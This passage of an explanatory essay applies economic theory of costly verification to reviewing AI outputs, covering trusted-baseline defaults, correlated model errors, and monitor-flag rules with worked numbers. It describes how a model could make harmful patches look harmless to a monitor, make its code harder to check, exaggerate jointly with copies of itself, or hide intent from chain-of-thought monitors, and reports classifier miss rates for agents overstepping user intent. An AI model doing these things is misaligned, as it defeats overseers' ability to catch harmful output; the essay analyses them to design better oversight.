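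| +3 | −6 | 3.2 − 5.8 = −2.6 | Don't invest | Production |
| +9 | −6 | 8.2 − 5.8 = 2.4 | Invest | Sales |

In the second row, the head of sales makes a large claim, 9 million, and nobody checks it. A false claim of 9 million would also have gone unnoticed, but it would have gained nothing, since a bare vote was enough to win. In the third row, a false claim of 9 million from sales would reverse the decision if believed, so the executive would check it, find the true figure of 3 million and not invest, just as if the head of sales had been honest.

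The constant-outcome condition is therefore slightly different here. If nobody checks an agent's claim, the decision is the same as if that agent had cast a bare vote.

Erlanson and Kleiner prove that no other rule gives the overseer a higher average payoff. With two agents, the baseline weights come from the same equation as the threshold in the favored-agent mechanism, so the sales weight of 3.2 is the earlier threshold of 0.32 on a scale ten times as large. The more it costs to check an agent, the more its bare vote counts and the less often the overseer checks it.

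They also use the model to suggest that the European Commission assume a fixed efficiency gain for a merger, even if the companies provide no documents, and discount claims that are expensive to verify. The Commission should work out which claims are decisive before it verifies any.

An agent could also lie about which side it is on. Erlanson and Kleiner rule this out by assuming that an agent's support is always good news for the overseer. Suppose the head of sales tended to favor investments that were bad for the company. His support might then deserve less weight than his opposition, and he would have a reason to vote against investments he wanted. With a conflict of interest that strong, the overseer has to check even some bare votes or adjust the weights until such a lie no longer helps him.

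### Why all weak claims count the same

Suppose the investment would earn sales 1 million and cost production 1.5 million. Both heads cast bare votes, and the weights add up to 1.4, so the executive invests and loses half a million. She could have avoided this by letting a claim of 1 million count for 1 million. But then a head of sales with a gain of 1 million would have claimed 3 million, and the executive would have had to start checking claims of that size.

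Erlanson and Kleiner show that it is never worth telling all the weak claims apart. The number of checks the principal needs depends on how much better each claim does than the worst-off type does, as in the proof for the favored-agent mechanism.

Now suppose only one type is worst off, say the type with a gain of exactly zero. The overseer could give this type a slightly better chance. Her decisions would change only when an agent's gain is exactly zero, which practically never happens. But every other claim now has a smaller advantage over the worst-off type, so she can check all of them less often. She checks less and loses almost nothing, so her original rule can't have been the best one.

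They also work out the magnitudes for an agent who is always in favor and whose type lies between 0 and 1. The overseer treats all types below some small number ε alike, giving each the group's average chance. This raises the lowest type's chance by some amount δ. She saves checks on all types above ε, so the saving is on the order of δ(1 − ε). Her decisions get worse only for types below ε, so the loss is on the order of δε. If ε is 0.01, the first quantity is 99 times the second. However little effort a check takes, the saving exceeds the loss if the group is small enough. The loss grows with the group, which is why she stops at a cutoff (4 million for sales) and considers specific claims above it.

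All of this assumes that agents care only about their own types. In the working-paper version, Erlanson and Kleiner also consider agents who care somewhat about the effects on others. A head of sales with a small gain might then not want to exaggerate even if nobody checked, because doing so could push the investment through when production would lose heavily. If agents care enough about each other, the executive can check large claims less often. Even if they care only a little, she can improve on the rule by letting people abstain. In a symmetric setting, agents with almost nothing at stake would prefer to abstain, and she would learn something without checking them. Erlanson and Kleiner don't find the best rule for such cases, but they suggest that the constant-outcome condition is so strict because agents in the basic model want their own way regardless of the consequences. An overseer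 whose agents partly share her goals can give them some influence without checking.

### Two agents who lie together

Under the voting rule, honesty is each agent's best choice whatever types the other agents have, provided that the others are honest. Suppose an agent favors the policy. If the policy passes when the agent tells the truth, the agent gains nothing by lying. If the policy fails, the agent can change the outcome only by making a claim high enough to be decisive. The overseer then checks the claim, discovers the lie and keeps the status quo. This argument doesn't depend on what the agent believes about the others' types, which Erlanson and Kleiner regard as a practical advantage of the rule.

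The requirement that the others are honest matters. In one example from the working paper, three agents have true types of −5, 2 and 2, so the policy would leave the overseer worse off by 1. Checks cost nothing, and a bare vote counts for 1.

| Claims | Sum of weights | Sum if one claim of 6 were a bare vote | Who faces a check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5, 2, 2 | −1 | – | Agent 1, who is honest | Status quo |
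| −5, 6, 2 | 3 | −2 | Agent 2, who is lying | Status quo |
| −5, 6, 6 | 7 | 2 | Nobody | New policy |

If agent 2 alone claims 6, its claim is decisive, so the overseer checks it and discovers the lie. If agent 3 also claims 6, the policy would pass even if one of the two had cast a bare vote instead. Neither claim is then decisive, so the overseer checks nobody and adopts a policy that makes her worse off.

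The two agents don't need to trust each other, because each has a reason to keep lying as long as the other does. If agent 2 told the truth instead, agent 3's claim would become decisive, the overseer would discover that lie, and agent 2 would lose the policy it wants. They also risk very little. If agent 1's type were −8, both false claims would be decisive and the overseer would discover both lies. She would then presumably keep the status quo, but with these types she would also have kept it if both agents had been honest.

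The problem arises because the rule tests whether each claim matters on its own, and these two matter only together. Saving money doesn't explain it, since the overseer could have checked everyone here for free. She could also check claims that are decisive in combination, but when checks cost money, she would then often pay to check honest agents whose claims she now accepts unchecked.

Erlanson and Kleiner attribute the failure to the lack of a private good. A policy applies to everybody, so the overseer can't withhold it from one liar without affecting the other. In the allocation problem, she can withhold the good from a single agent. An agent that isn't favored gets the good only if she has checked its claim, so another agent's lie can't help it avoid a check. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that honesty is therefore optimal under their rule whatever the other agents do.

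An agent that isn't favored and has a low type still gets nothing whatever it says, so it is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Ben-Porath and colleagues remove this indifference with a small modification. If a check exposes a lie, the overseer picks another agent at random, checks it, and gives it the good only if it told the truth. An agent with a low type now has a reason to be honest, because it may get the good if another agent is caught lying. The modification changes nothing when everyone is honest, since it takes effect only after a lie. The second check is needed because, if the good went unchecked to the agent with the next-highest claim, one agent could tell an enormous lie and get caught, and the good would go to another agent that told a slightly smaller lie.

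An overseer who takes advice from several copies of the same AI model has particular reason to worry about joint lies. Even if the copies don't coordinate, whatever leads one to exaggerate will probably lead the others to exaggerate too.

### What the argument requires

The argument that an unchecked default doesn't reward lying depends on five conditions, so it applies to a rule for reviewing AI outputs only if the rule meets all five.

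1. A constant outcome where nobody checks. An agent must get the same thing whatever it says, or at least nothing better than it would have got without making a special claim.
2. A trigger that the agent can't influence except through its claim. In these models, an agent that wants something better than the default has to ask for it, and asking is what leads to the check. The two liars in the voting example got around this because each one's claim kept the other's from being decisive.
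3. A check that reveals the truth. A liar usually ends up no worse off than if it had been honest, so even a small chance of getting past the check can make lying worthwhile. For this reason, Erlanson and Kleiner find that checking only decisive claims is no longer enough when checks can fail.
4. An agent that responds to incentives. The models assume that an agent works out which claim will get it the most and then makes that claim. If an agent exaggerates out of habit, removing the reward for exaggeration won't stop it.
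5. An overseer who keeps to the rule. She has to go on paying for checks that never find a lie, and go on ignoring weak claims that she believes.

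## A trusted baseline as the default

When the two patches agree, the baseline rule lets the team merge the strong model's patch unread. The team could merge the weaker model's patch instead, and the constant-outcome condition holds only if it does.

### Two versions of the rule

In the strict version of the rule, the team uses the weaker model's patch whenever the two patches agree, so the strong model's patch ships only after a review. Without a review, the weaker model's patch ships whatever the strong model wrote, which satisfies the constant-outcome condition. The strong model therefore gains nothing by making a bad patch resemble the baseline, and the only risk from unreviewed code comes from the baseline.

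In the tolerant version, the team uses the strong model's patch because it is close enough to the baseline. The condition then fails, because what ships unread depends on which of the patches within the tolerance the strong model submits. A model that optimizes only for merging has no reason to submit the best of these patches rather than the worst. Compared with using the baseline, the team can lose at most the gap between the baseline and the worst patch within the tolerance.

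How bad that is depends on what the tolerance measures. If a hospital's table recommends 50 mg of a drug and the hospital accepts any advice between 45 and 55 mg, the dose will be off by at most 10%, and a pharmacist can judge in advance whether that is dangerous. A tolerance of one line of code gives no such assurance, because a one-line change can be harmless or break the whole product.

In the patch example, the strong model's patch is still equally likely to be worth 8, 4 or minus 6 hours, and a review takes two hours. As before, the weaker model's patch is worth 4 hours four times in five and minus 1 otherwise. Suppose also that the strong model's patch worth 4 hours is the same plain fix as the weaker model's good patch, and that the two models' successes on a bug are independent. The patches then agree for 27% of bugs.

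| Rule | Share of bugs with a review | Average hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the baseline | 0% | 3.0 |
| Review only claims of 8, otherwise use the baseline | 33% | 4.0 |
| Baseline rule, strict version | 73% | 3.5 |
| Baseline rule, tolerant version, no harmful patch inside the tolerance | 73% | 3.5 |
| Baseline rule, tolerant version, every harmful patch inside the tolerance | 40% | 1.2 |

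The strict version beats the baseline alone, but it does worse than the selective rule and needs more than twice as many reviews. A patch may differ from the baseline without the strong model claiming it is better, but under the strict version the engineer never asks the model how good its patch is, so she reviews every harmful patch. Under the selective rule, the model has no reason to hide that a patch is harmful, so she skips it.

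The last row is worse than believing every claim, which saved 2 hours, because the team merges all the harmful patches and also spends time reviewing good ones. If more than 23% of harmful patches fall inside the tolerance, the team would do better to stop using the strong model.

### When free choice inside limits is acceptable

There is still a respectable economic argument for letting an agent choose freely within limits. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) studies an overseer whose agent is better informed and has somewhat different aims, such as a head office that sets budgets for its division managers.

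Suppose each manager knows how much a project needs, and that amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150. Head office wants to spend exactly that amount, but the manager wants to spend 12 more. The paper's illustrations use these numbers divided by 100. Head office's loss is the square of the gap between what the manager spends and what the project needs, so large errors count for much more than small ones.

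If head office gives every project 100, the average loss is 833. If it lets managers spend what they like, the loss is 144, because they always overspend by 12. The best simple limit lets managers spend anything up to 138 without being checked, which reduces the loss to 121.

This works because a manager with a small project doesn't want a large budget. One who needs 60 will spend 72, even though 138 is available. Head office therefore benefits from the information in the manager's choice without paying for a check.

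Halac and Yared then add checks. Under their "threshold with an escape clause", the agent can choose anything up to a limit, or ask for a check and receive exactly what the check justifies. With a limit of 100, for example, managers who need up to 88 spend what they like, and those who need between 88 and 112 spend 100. Those who need more than 112 ask for a check and get what they need. Head office checks 38% of projects, and its average loss falls to 66, not counting the cost of the checks.

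Halac and Yared prove that a rule of this form is optimal if checks cost little enough. If checks cost more, it can be better to check only agents with intermediate needs. This stops agents with smaller needs from asking for more and saves the cost of checking those with the greatest needs. But the overseer then has to let the agents with the greatest needs overspend, and be generous to the ones she checks so that they don't pretend to need more. Checking everyone is never optimal, however little a check costs.

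The crucial assumption is that the agent's bias is moderate. Halac and Yared also consider an agent with an extreme bias, who always wants more. They note that Townsend assumes such an agent, as do Ben-Porath and colleagues. This agent takes the highest amount allowed whatever the project needs, so its choice carries no information and letting it choose doesn't help the overseer. The best rule then gives the same amount to everyone she doesn't check, which is the constant-outcome condition again. In the budget example, letting managers choose already stops helping when they want 50 more than head office does.

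So a tolerance can be reasonable for a strong model that tries to write good patches but, say, makes them slightly too elaborate. The loss is then about the size of the gap between the model's preferences and the team's, which may be far smaller than the loss from the worst patch within the tolerance. But the engineer needs to know what the model is aiming for. Head office can set an upper limit on spending and no lower one because it knows that managers overspend, and by roughly how much. Without similar knowledge of the model, the engineer has to plan for the worst patch the tolerance allows.

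### Who should be the default

The theorem also helps with choosing the baseline, since the overseer should favor the agent with the highest threshold. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that a better distribution of types, less risk, and a higher cost of checking each raise an agent's threshold. The table changes one of these at a time for an agent whose type is spread evenly over a range.

| Range of types | Average type | Cost of a check | Threshold |
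|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 to 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

An agent whose value is less uncertain is a better default because checking it would reveal little. This is a good reason to use a weaker, well-understood model as the baseline. Suppose the weaker model's patches are always worth between 0.35 and 0.55, with an average of 0.45, while the strong model's patches average 0.50. The weaker model's threshold is also 0.45, but the strong model's is only 0.32, so the weaker model should be the default.

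The effect of checking costs is more troubling. If the cost of checking the strong model is 0.25 instead of 0.08, its threshold rises to 0.46 and it replaces the weaker model as the default. Its patches are no better, but the higher checking cost means the overseer does better to accept them unread unless the weaker model makes a strong claim.

Ben-Porath and colleagues warn that every agent therefore has an incentive to make itself harder to check if doing so could make it the favored agent. For example, if two agents have types spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a checking cost of 0.08 each, and agent 1 is favored, agent 2 gets the good 42% of the time. If agent 2 raises its own checking cost to 0.10, it becomes the favored agent and gets the good 58% of the time. The overseer's average payoff falls from 0.608 to 0.605, so she might hardly notice.

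She can remove this incentive by committing to agent 1 as the default, even if the cost of checking agent 2 changes. If agent 2 then made itself harder to check, its chance would fall to 40%, because she subtracts the cost of a check from its claim. If it did so anyway, she would lose another 0.005 by keeping agent 1 as the default.

An AI model can have this effect unintentionally, by writing the hard-to-validate code that developers described in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*. A team that responds by reviewing less of this code is treating the difficulty of checking it as a reason to trust it. This may be the best use of the team's time under the theorem's assumptions, but it gives the model that writes the least readable code an advantage in becoming the default.

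A default may also be used only rarely. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a favored agent that is worth 1 on average and expensive to check. Its rival is worth between 0.99 and 1.99 and costs almost nothing to check. The favored agent gets the good only slightly more than 1% of the time.

### Rare disasters matter and rare triumphs don't

An agent's average can fail to reflect the facts that matter most for accepting it unchecked. The earlier agent has types between 0 and 1 and a checking cost of 0.08. If the overseer's fallback is worth 0, she should accept this agent unchecked, which earns her 0.50 rather than the 0.42 she would earn by checking its claims. But the agent's output might also have a 1% chance of doing serious harm. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that their results allow such losses to be arbitrarily large when the overseer can keep the good.

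| Agent | Average if she never checks | Average if she checks claims above 0.08 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types between 0 and 1 | **0.50** | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| The same, with a 1% chance of a loss of 10 | 0.40 | **0.42** | −2.08 |
| The same, with a 1% chance of a loss of 100 | −0.51 | **0.42** | −92.08 |
| The same, with a 1% chance of a loss of 100 and a 1% chance of a gain of 1,000 | 9.49 | **10.41** | −92.08 |

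With a 1% chance of losing 100, the overseer should accept the agent unchecked only if her fallback would cost her more than 92. If the fallback is worth 0, she should check once the probability of harm multiplied by its size exceeds the cost of a check, which here means any loss above 8. With a loss of 10, the unchecked agent is still worth 0.40 on average, but checking it is worth slightly more.

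The last row shows why a model's successes can't make up for this. An occasional gain of 1,000 makes the agent extremely valuable but doesn't change its threshold. The overseer keeps the gain and avoids the loss by checking, so she should use the agent but not accept its outputs without reading them.

The baseline has to pass the same test, since the strict version relies on it completely. A long record of good patches is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model with a 1% chance of disaster on each bug has a 37% chance of getting through 100 bugs without one, and a 5% chance of getting through 300. The overseer should therefore call a baseline "trusted" only if something, such as narrow permissions or a procedure whose worst outcome she knows, gives her reason to rule out severe failures. She should not call it trusted just because it is familiar or does well on average.

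### Whether agreement means that an answer is right

The comparison can catch some of the baseline's failures. If the weaker model writes a bad patch and the strong model writes a good one, the patches differ, the engineer reviews the strong patch, and the team merges it. How often this helps depends on how often the two models fail on the same bugs.

Suppose the baseline answers 80% of multiple-choice questions correctly and the strong model 90%, and each question has three wrong options. The table compares two cases. In the first, the models' errors are independent. In the second, both models are wrong on 8% of questions, and on 60% of those they choose the same wrong option.

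| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72.0% | 78.0% |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 0.7% | 4.8% |
| Different answers, so the overseer checks | 27.3% | 17.2% |
| Wrong answers among those that agree | 0.9% | 5.8% |

The models are equally accurate in both cases, but when they share errors, an answer they agree on is about six times as likely to be wrong. The overseer also checks less often, so the rule seems to take less effort and work better even though it catches fewer errors.

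Engineers encountered this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and a vote among the versions hides individual faults. This is reliable only if the versions tend to fail on different inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested independently written programs and found that they often failed on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the shared failures to similar readings of an ambiguous specification, common design strategies and overlapping ways of reasoning, which can occur even if the programmers never talk to each other. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with AI coding agents and reports that voting groups were still more reliable on average than single programs.

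*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors in language models. It compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong on the first leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

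Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One pair from two companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. An overseer therefore can't assume that a baseline from another provider makes independent errors.

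Using a different measure, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

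Part of the agreement on wrong answers may come from the questions. If one wrong option is much more plausible than the others, models will agree on it more often than random choice would predict. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair of models with what other models chose on the same question. This comparison helps explain why models fail together, but it matters less to the overseer, because a wrong answer that both her models choose goes unchecked whatever the reason they agree.

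Newer studies have found shared errors in different tasks. In a benchmark on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) looks at rough numerical estimates, with no set options to choose from. Across pairs of 15 small models, the average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that give less weight to extreme cases. Models from the same family didn't share noticeably more errors than others.

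A team could also do without a second model by asking the strong model the same question several times and accepting answers that stay the same. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with 50 answers per question. More consistent answers were more likely to be right, but the relationship was weak. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a difficult science question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and newer ones would get more of these questions right, but repeating a question still wouldn't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

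*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) provides the most encouraging evidence for the baseline rule. It examines models that judge which of two answers is better. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers, but only 0.07 between a frontier model and an open-weight one. The open-weight judges were less accurate, so a weaker model may be a more useful baseline than a second model of the same strength. The study doesn't identify the cause of the lower correlation, and judging two answers is a different task from writing a patch. A weaker baseline also disagrees more often, so it requires more checks.

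Shared errors do less damage to the strict version than to a rule that treats agreement as proof. Under the strict version, only the baseline's own work ships unread, so shared errors can't make more bad output ship unread than always using the baseline would. But they reduce what the overseer gains from the comparison, and they violate the theorem's assumption that types are independent. The rule that is best for independent types may therefore no longer be best for her, even if no agent gains by lying.

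### When two outputs are never the same

Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare, but two models asked to fix the same bug will seldom write identical code, and two reports on the same question will almost never match. If the engineer reviews every strong patch that isn't identical to the weaker model's patch, she will review almost all of them. This saves 3 hours per bug, the same as she would save by never using the strong model.

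To review less, she needs a measure of similarity that ignores unimportant differences. She could run both patches on the same tests, but matching results would show only that the patches behave alike on the inputs she tested. Or she could ask another AI model whether the patches do the same thing, but then she has to trust that model as well as the baseline.

Such judges should be used with care. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to decide whether answers from 39 models were correct, without showing them the right answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for the models' accuracy. One judge rated a small model from its own family 71% correct and a larger model from another family 67%, although the larger model had done better on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues found that judges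 overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. These judges assessed correctness rather than similarity, but a judge that overlooks an error it shares could also overlook the difference between a good patch and a bad one.

A poor similarity measure is more dangerous in the tolerant version of the rule than in the strict one. Suppose the judge wrongly rates two patches as equivalent. In the strict version, the team merges the baseline. If the strong patch was worth 8 hours, the team saves 3 hours instead of 6. If it was worth minus 6, the mistake helps, because the team avoids a pointless review. In the tolerant version, the team merges the harmful patch and ends up 9 hours worse off than with the baseline.

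The baseline rule is most practical when the part of the output that matters is small and easy to compare, such as a dose, a category or a yes-or-no decision. For open-ended work, the engineer can go back to the selective rule, which needs no similarity measure because the strong model's own claim triggers the review. But she will still spend time on reviews if the model exaggerates without gaining anything by it, and she will end up using the baseline instead of a good patch if the model undersells that patch.

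## A monitor's flag as the trigger

The flag rule is easier to apply to open-ended work than the baseline rule because it doesn't require a second patch for comparison or a claim about the patch's value. But a patch that raises no suspicion ships as the strong model wrote it, whereas under the economic rule an agent that makes no strong claim gets a fixed outcome.

### What ships unread

Suppose the monitor flags 90% of harmful patches and 2% of good ones. As before, the strong model's patch is equally likely to save 8 hours, save 4 hours or lose 6 hours, and a review takes 2 hours. If a flagged patch fails review, the team uses the weaker model's patch, which saves 3 hours on average.

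The engineer then reviews patches for 31% of bugs, and the team saves 4.1 hours per bug, slightly more than the 4.0 hours under the selective rule. This is consistent with the theorem because the monitor gives the engineer information about each patch that the theorem's overseer doesn't have. The table shows how the result depends on the monitor's miss rate if false alarms stay at 2%.

| Harmful patches the monitor misses | Average hours saved per bug |
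|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3 |
| 10% | 4.1 |
| 25% | 3.7 |
| 56% | 3.0 |
| 100% | 2.0 |

The flag rule beats the selective rule if the monitor misses fewer than 13% of harmful patches. If it misses 56%, the flag rule is no better for the team than using the weaker model for everything.

But the miss rate depends partly on what the strong model writes. An ordinary harmful patch has a 10% chance of being merged, but that would rise to 98% if the monitor couldn't tell it from a good patch. A model that optimizes only for getting patches merged therefore gains by making a bad patch look good. The constant-outcome condition fails because what the model writes affects both the content that ships unread and the chance that it does.

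The formula in the theorem's proof requires the engineer to check each claim with a probability at least equal to its chance of success minus the worst-off type's chance. Here, good patches always go in and harmful ones go in 10% of the time, so she would have to review at least 90% of the patches that look good, but she reviews only 2%.

The theorem's guarantee of truthfulness doesn't apply to the flag rule. Under this rule, the model doesn't report what the patch is worth. The closest thing to a truthful report is a patch that looks as good or as bad as it is, and the rule gives the model no reason to write one.

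### A free signal about the agent

The economic theory closest to the flag rule is in Kattwinkel and Knoepfle's *Costless Information and Costly Verification* (2023). In their model, an overseer gets a free hint about the agent's type before she decides whether to run a costly check. For example, an employer has references before she invites a candidate to a costly assessment, and a judge has the results of an investigation before the trial.

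The overseer decides whether to accept one agent's proposal. Accepting is worth v to her, which can be negative, and refusing is worth zero. The agent knows v and wants her to accept regardless of its value. As in the theorem, an exact check costs c and neither side can pay the other. The overseer also sees a signal that the agent doesn't see, and a higher signal is evidence of a higher v. She commits to a rule before she sees the signal.

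In the working-paper version, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle prove that the best rule has a cut-off:

- If the signal is above the cut-off, the overseer accepts the proposal without a check, whatever the agent claims.
- If the signal is below the cut-off, she refuses by default, but the agent can appeal. She checks every appeal and accepts the proposal if v turns out to be more than the cost of the check.

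To find the cut-off, compare the two treatments for a given signal. If the overseer accepts everything unread, she saves the cost c on each proposal worth more than c. She also gains the full value of proposals worth between zero and c, which are too small to justify an appeal. Against this, she suffers the full loss from harmful proposals. She should therefore accept without checking if

E[min(v, c) | signal] > 0

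In the patch example, refusing means using the weaker model's patch, so v is the strong patch's value minus three hours. The possible values of v are 5, 1 and −9, and c is 2. Without a monitor, the average of min(v, c) is (2 + 1 − 9)/3 = −2. Because this is negative, the engineer should refuse by default and check only claims of 8, as under the selective rule. With a monitor, she should merge a patch unread if its chance of being harmful, given the score, is below one in seven, or about 14%. An unflagged patch is harmful 5% of the time and a flagged one 96% of the time, so the flag clearly separates patches she should merge unread from those she shouldn't.

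The best rule here is thus to merge unflagged patches unread and replace flagged ones with the weaker model's patch, unless the strong model appeals by claiming that its patch is worth 8. This rule saves the team 4.7 hours per bug, and the engineer reviews patches for fewer than 1% of bugs. The ordinary flag rule saves 4.1 hours per bug because she spends most of her time reading flagged patches that she then rejects.

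A model with a harmful patch would neither gain nor lose by appealing, since the check would expose the patch and it would stay refused. But if the model appealed every time, the engineer would again have to review nearly every flagged patch. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle solve this by having the overseer accept a small share of refused proposals from agents that don't appeal. An agent then appeals only if it expects to succeed. The share can be as small as the overseer likes, so she loses almost nothing by accepting these proposals.

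Under their rule, accepting an AI's work unread would not by itself reward lying, because for any given signal, the AI's chance of acceptance without a check is the same whatever it claims. The constant-outcome condition holds for each signal separately, even though the AI does much better with some signals than others.

### Whether the overseer should reveal the signal

Kattwinkel and Knoepfle show that the overseer gains nothing by keeping the signal secret, even though an agent that doesn't know the signal has to guess whether a lie would lead to a check. They illustrate this with a court where half of all defendants are guilty and the early evidence points the right way two times in three.

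Suppose, for illustration, that the judge wants to acquit every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. If defendants know the evidence, she can keep the guilty from pleading innocent by trying half of those who plead innocent, so a quarter of all cases go to trial.

If the evidence is secret, she needs only half as many trials. When the evidence points to guilt, she tries three quarters of those who plead innocent, and when it points to innocence, she tries nobody. A guilty defendant expects a two-thirds chance of incriminating evidence, so a false plea gets him acquitted half the time, which is no more often than an honest plea would.

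But the judge doesn't need secrecy to get this saving. She can acquit the guilty every time the early evidence points to innocence and a quarter of the time when it points to guilt, which still acquits half of them overall. With the same small number of trials, a guilty defendant then has no reason to lie even if he knows the evidence. The judge is no worse off, because acquitting a guilty person is equally bad whatever the early evidence showed.

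The result does not hold if a higher signal directly makes acceptance less valuable. For example, if the signal is the known value of an alternative that tends to be good when the agent's proposal is good, the overseer does better to keep the signal secret. Two AI models working on the same bugs could easily be in this position, because both do well on easy bugs. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle infer that favored-agent mechanisms remain optimal when agents' types are negatively correlated, but not always when they are positively correlated.

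### When the agent writes the signal

In Kattwinkel and Knoepfle's model, the link between type and signal is fixed before the agent acts, so the agent can choose its claim but not its signal. For example, the candidate doesn't write her own references, and the defendant doesn't write the investigators' report. This assumption fits an AI monitor less well because the monitor reads text that the AI wrote.

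If a model could make every harmful patch look harmless, about a third of unflagged patches would be harmful, well above the 14% at which the engineer should stop merging them unread. The theory also gives no reason to show the model its scores. Publishing a candidate's reference is safe if the candidate can't change it, but a model could use its scores to learn what the monitor looks for.

Developers can reduce an agent's influence on its monitor. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model approves or blocks actions that would otherwise need the user's permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the second model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because these might persuade it to make a bad decision. It doesn't see the results of earlier commands either, because those could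 contain hostile instructions from a web page or a file.

Anthropic also tried adding the agent's explanations and command results to the classifier's input, which made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Showing the classifier only the commands gave the fewest misses, but made it block actions the user had plainly asked for.

The agent still writes the commands, so its influence is smaller but not gone. An engineer could add signals that the model doesn't write, such as whether a bug report concerns the payment system.

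Monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers or acts, take the opposite approach by using more of the agent's own text. This can work because the model writes its reasoning to solve the task, not to persuade anyone. It stops working if training or instructions give the model an incentive to make its reasoning look good, and OpenAI has found that models can then hide their intent.

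### What a miss rate guarantees

Without truthfulness, the overseer can still rely on a statistical guarantee:

harmful outputs passed = number harmful × miss rate

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 20 are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful outputs and 2% of the others. The engineer then has about 218 outputs to review, 18 harmful and about 200 harmless, so only about 8% of the flags are correct. The monitor misses the other two harmful outputs.

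The monitor cuts her workload by 98%, but whether the remaining reviews are worth doing depends on how much harm a bad patch does. If each review takes two hours, she spends about 24 hours for every harmful patch she catches. Merging a patch worth minus 6 hours instead of the weaker model's patch, worth 3, sets the team back only nine hours, so she would do better to merge everything unread. If a harmful patch sets the team back a hundred hours, the reviews are clearly worth doing.

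The next table keeps the same monitor and changes only the number of harmful outputs.

| Harmful outputs among 10,000 | Flags | Share of flags that are right | Harmful outputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 202 | 1% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 218 | 8% | 2 |
| 200 | 376 | 48% | 20 |
| 2,000 | 1,960 | 92% | 200 |

When harm becomes rare, nearly every flag is a false alarm, even though the monitor is as good as before. The engineer might conclude that the monitor has got worse and stop taking it seriously. When harm is common enough that most flags are right, she may be pleased with the monitor even though a hundred times as many harmful outputs pass as when harm is rare.

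The formula gives an average. If the monitor misses each harmful output independently, it catches all 20 in about 12% of such batches and misses four or more in about 13%.

The engineer also doesn't observe either of the numbers in the formula. Suppose the monitor catches only half of the harmful outputs, and she finds 10. If she still assumes it catches 90%, she concludes that there were 11 in total and that one got through, when in fact 10 did. A monitor that gets worse makes the AI look safer, and she can't discover this without reading some unflagged outputs.

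A miss rate is an average over a particular set of harmful outputs, so it holds only while new harmful outputs resemble that set. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of obvious problems and 30% of subtle ones. If 87% of the harmful outputs in its test were obvious, its overall catch rate was 90%. If half of the harmful outputs in actual use are subtle, the rate falls to about 65%, and seven of the 20 harmful outputs pass instead of two. The mixture can change because users bring new kinds of tasks, the company replaces the model, or training rewards outputs that the monitor doesn't flag.

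### How often one classifier misses

Claude Code's auto mode is a good test of the flag rule because Anthropic has reported both kinds of error. The system allows edits inside the user's project, and harmless operations such as reading files, without consulting the classifier. Everything else goes through up to two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier considers it again, this time with written reasoning.

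Anthropic estimated false alarms from 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. It estimated misses from 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and from 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it didn't belong.

| | False alarms, real traffic | Misses, real overstepping | Misses, synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
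| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. If 20 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the filter alone would raise about 870 flags and pass one or two dangerous actions. Both stages together would raise about 57 flags and pass three or four. Anthropic chose to use both stages because people would go back to using no protection if the tool constantly interrupted them.

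With only 52 cases, the true miss rate on real overstepping could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only cases that somebody noticed, because an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. If nobody noticed the subtlest cases, the real rate could be higher.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" a pull request doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history. A better detector of dangerous commands wouldn't fix this, because the missing information is what the user meant.

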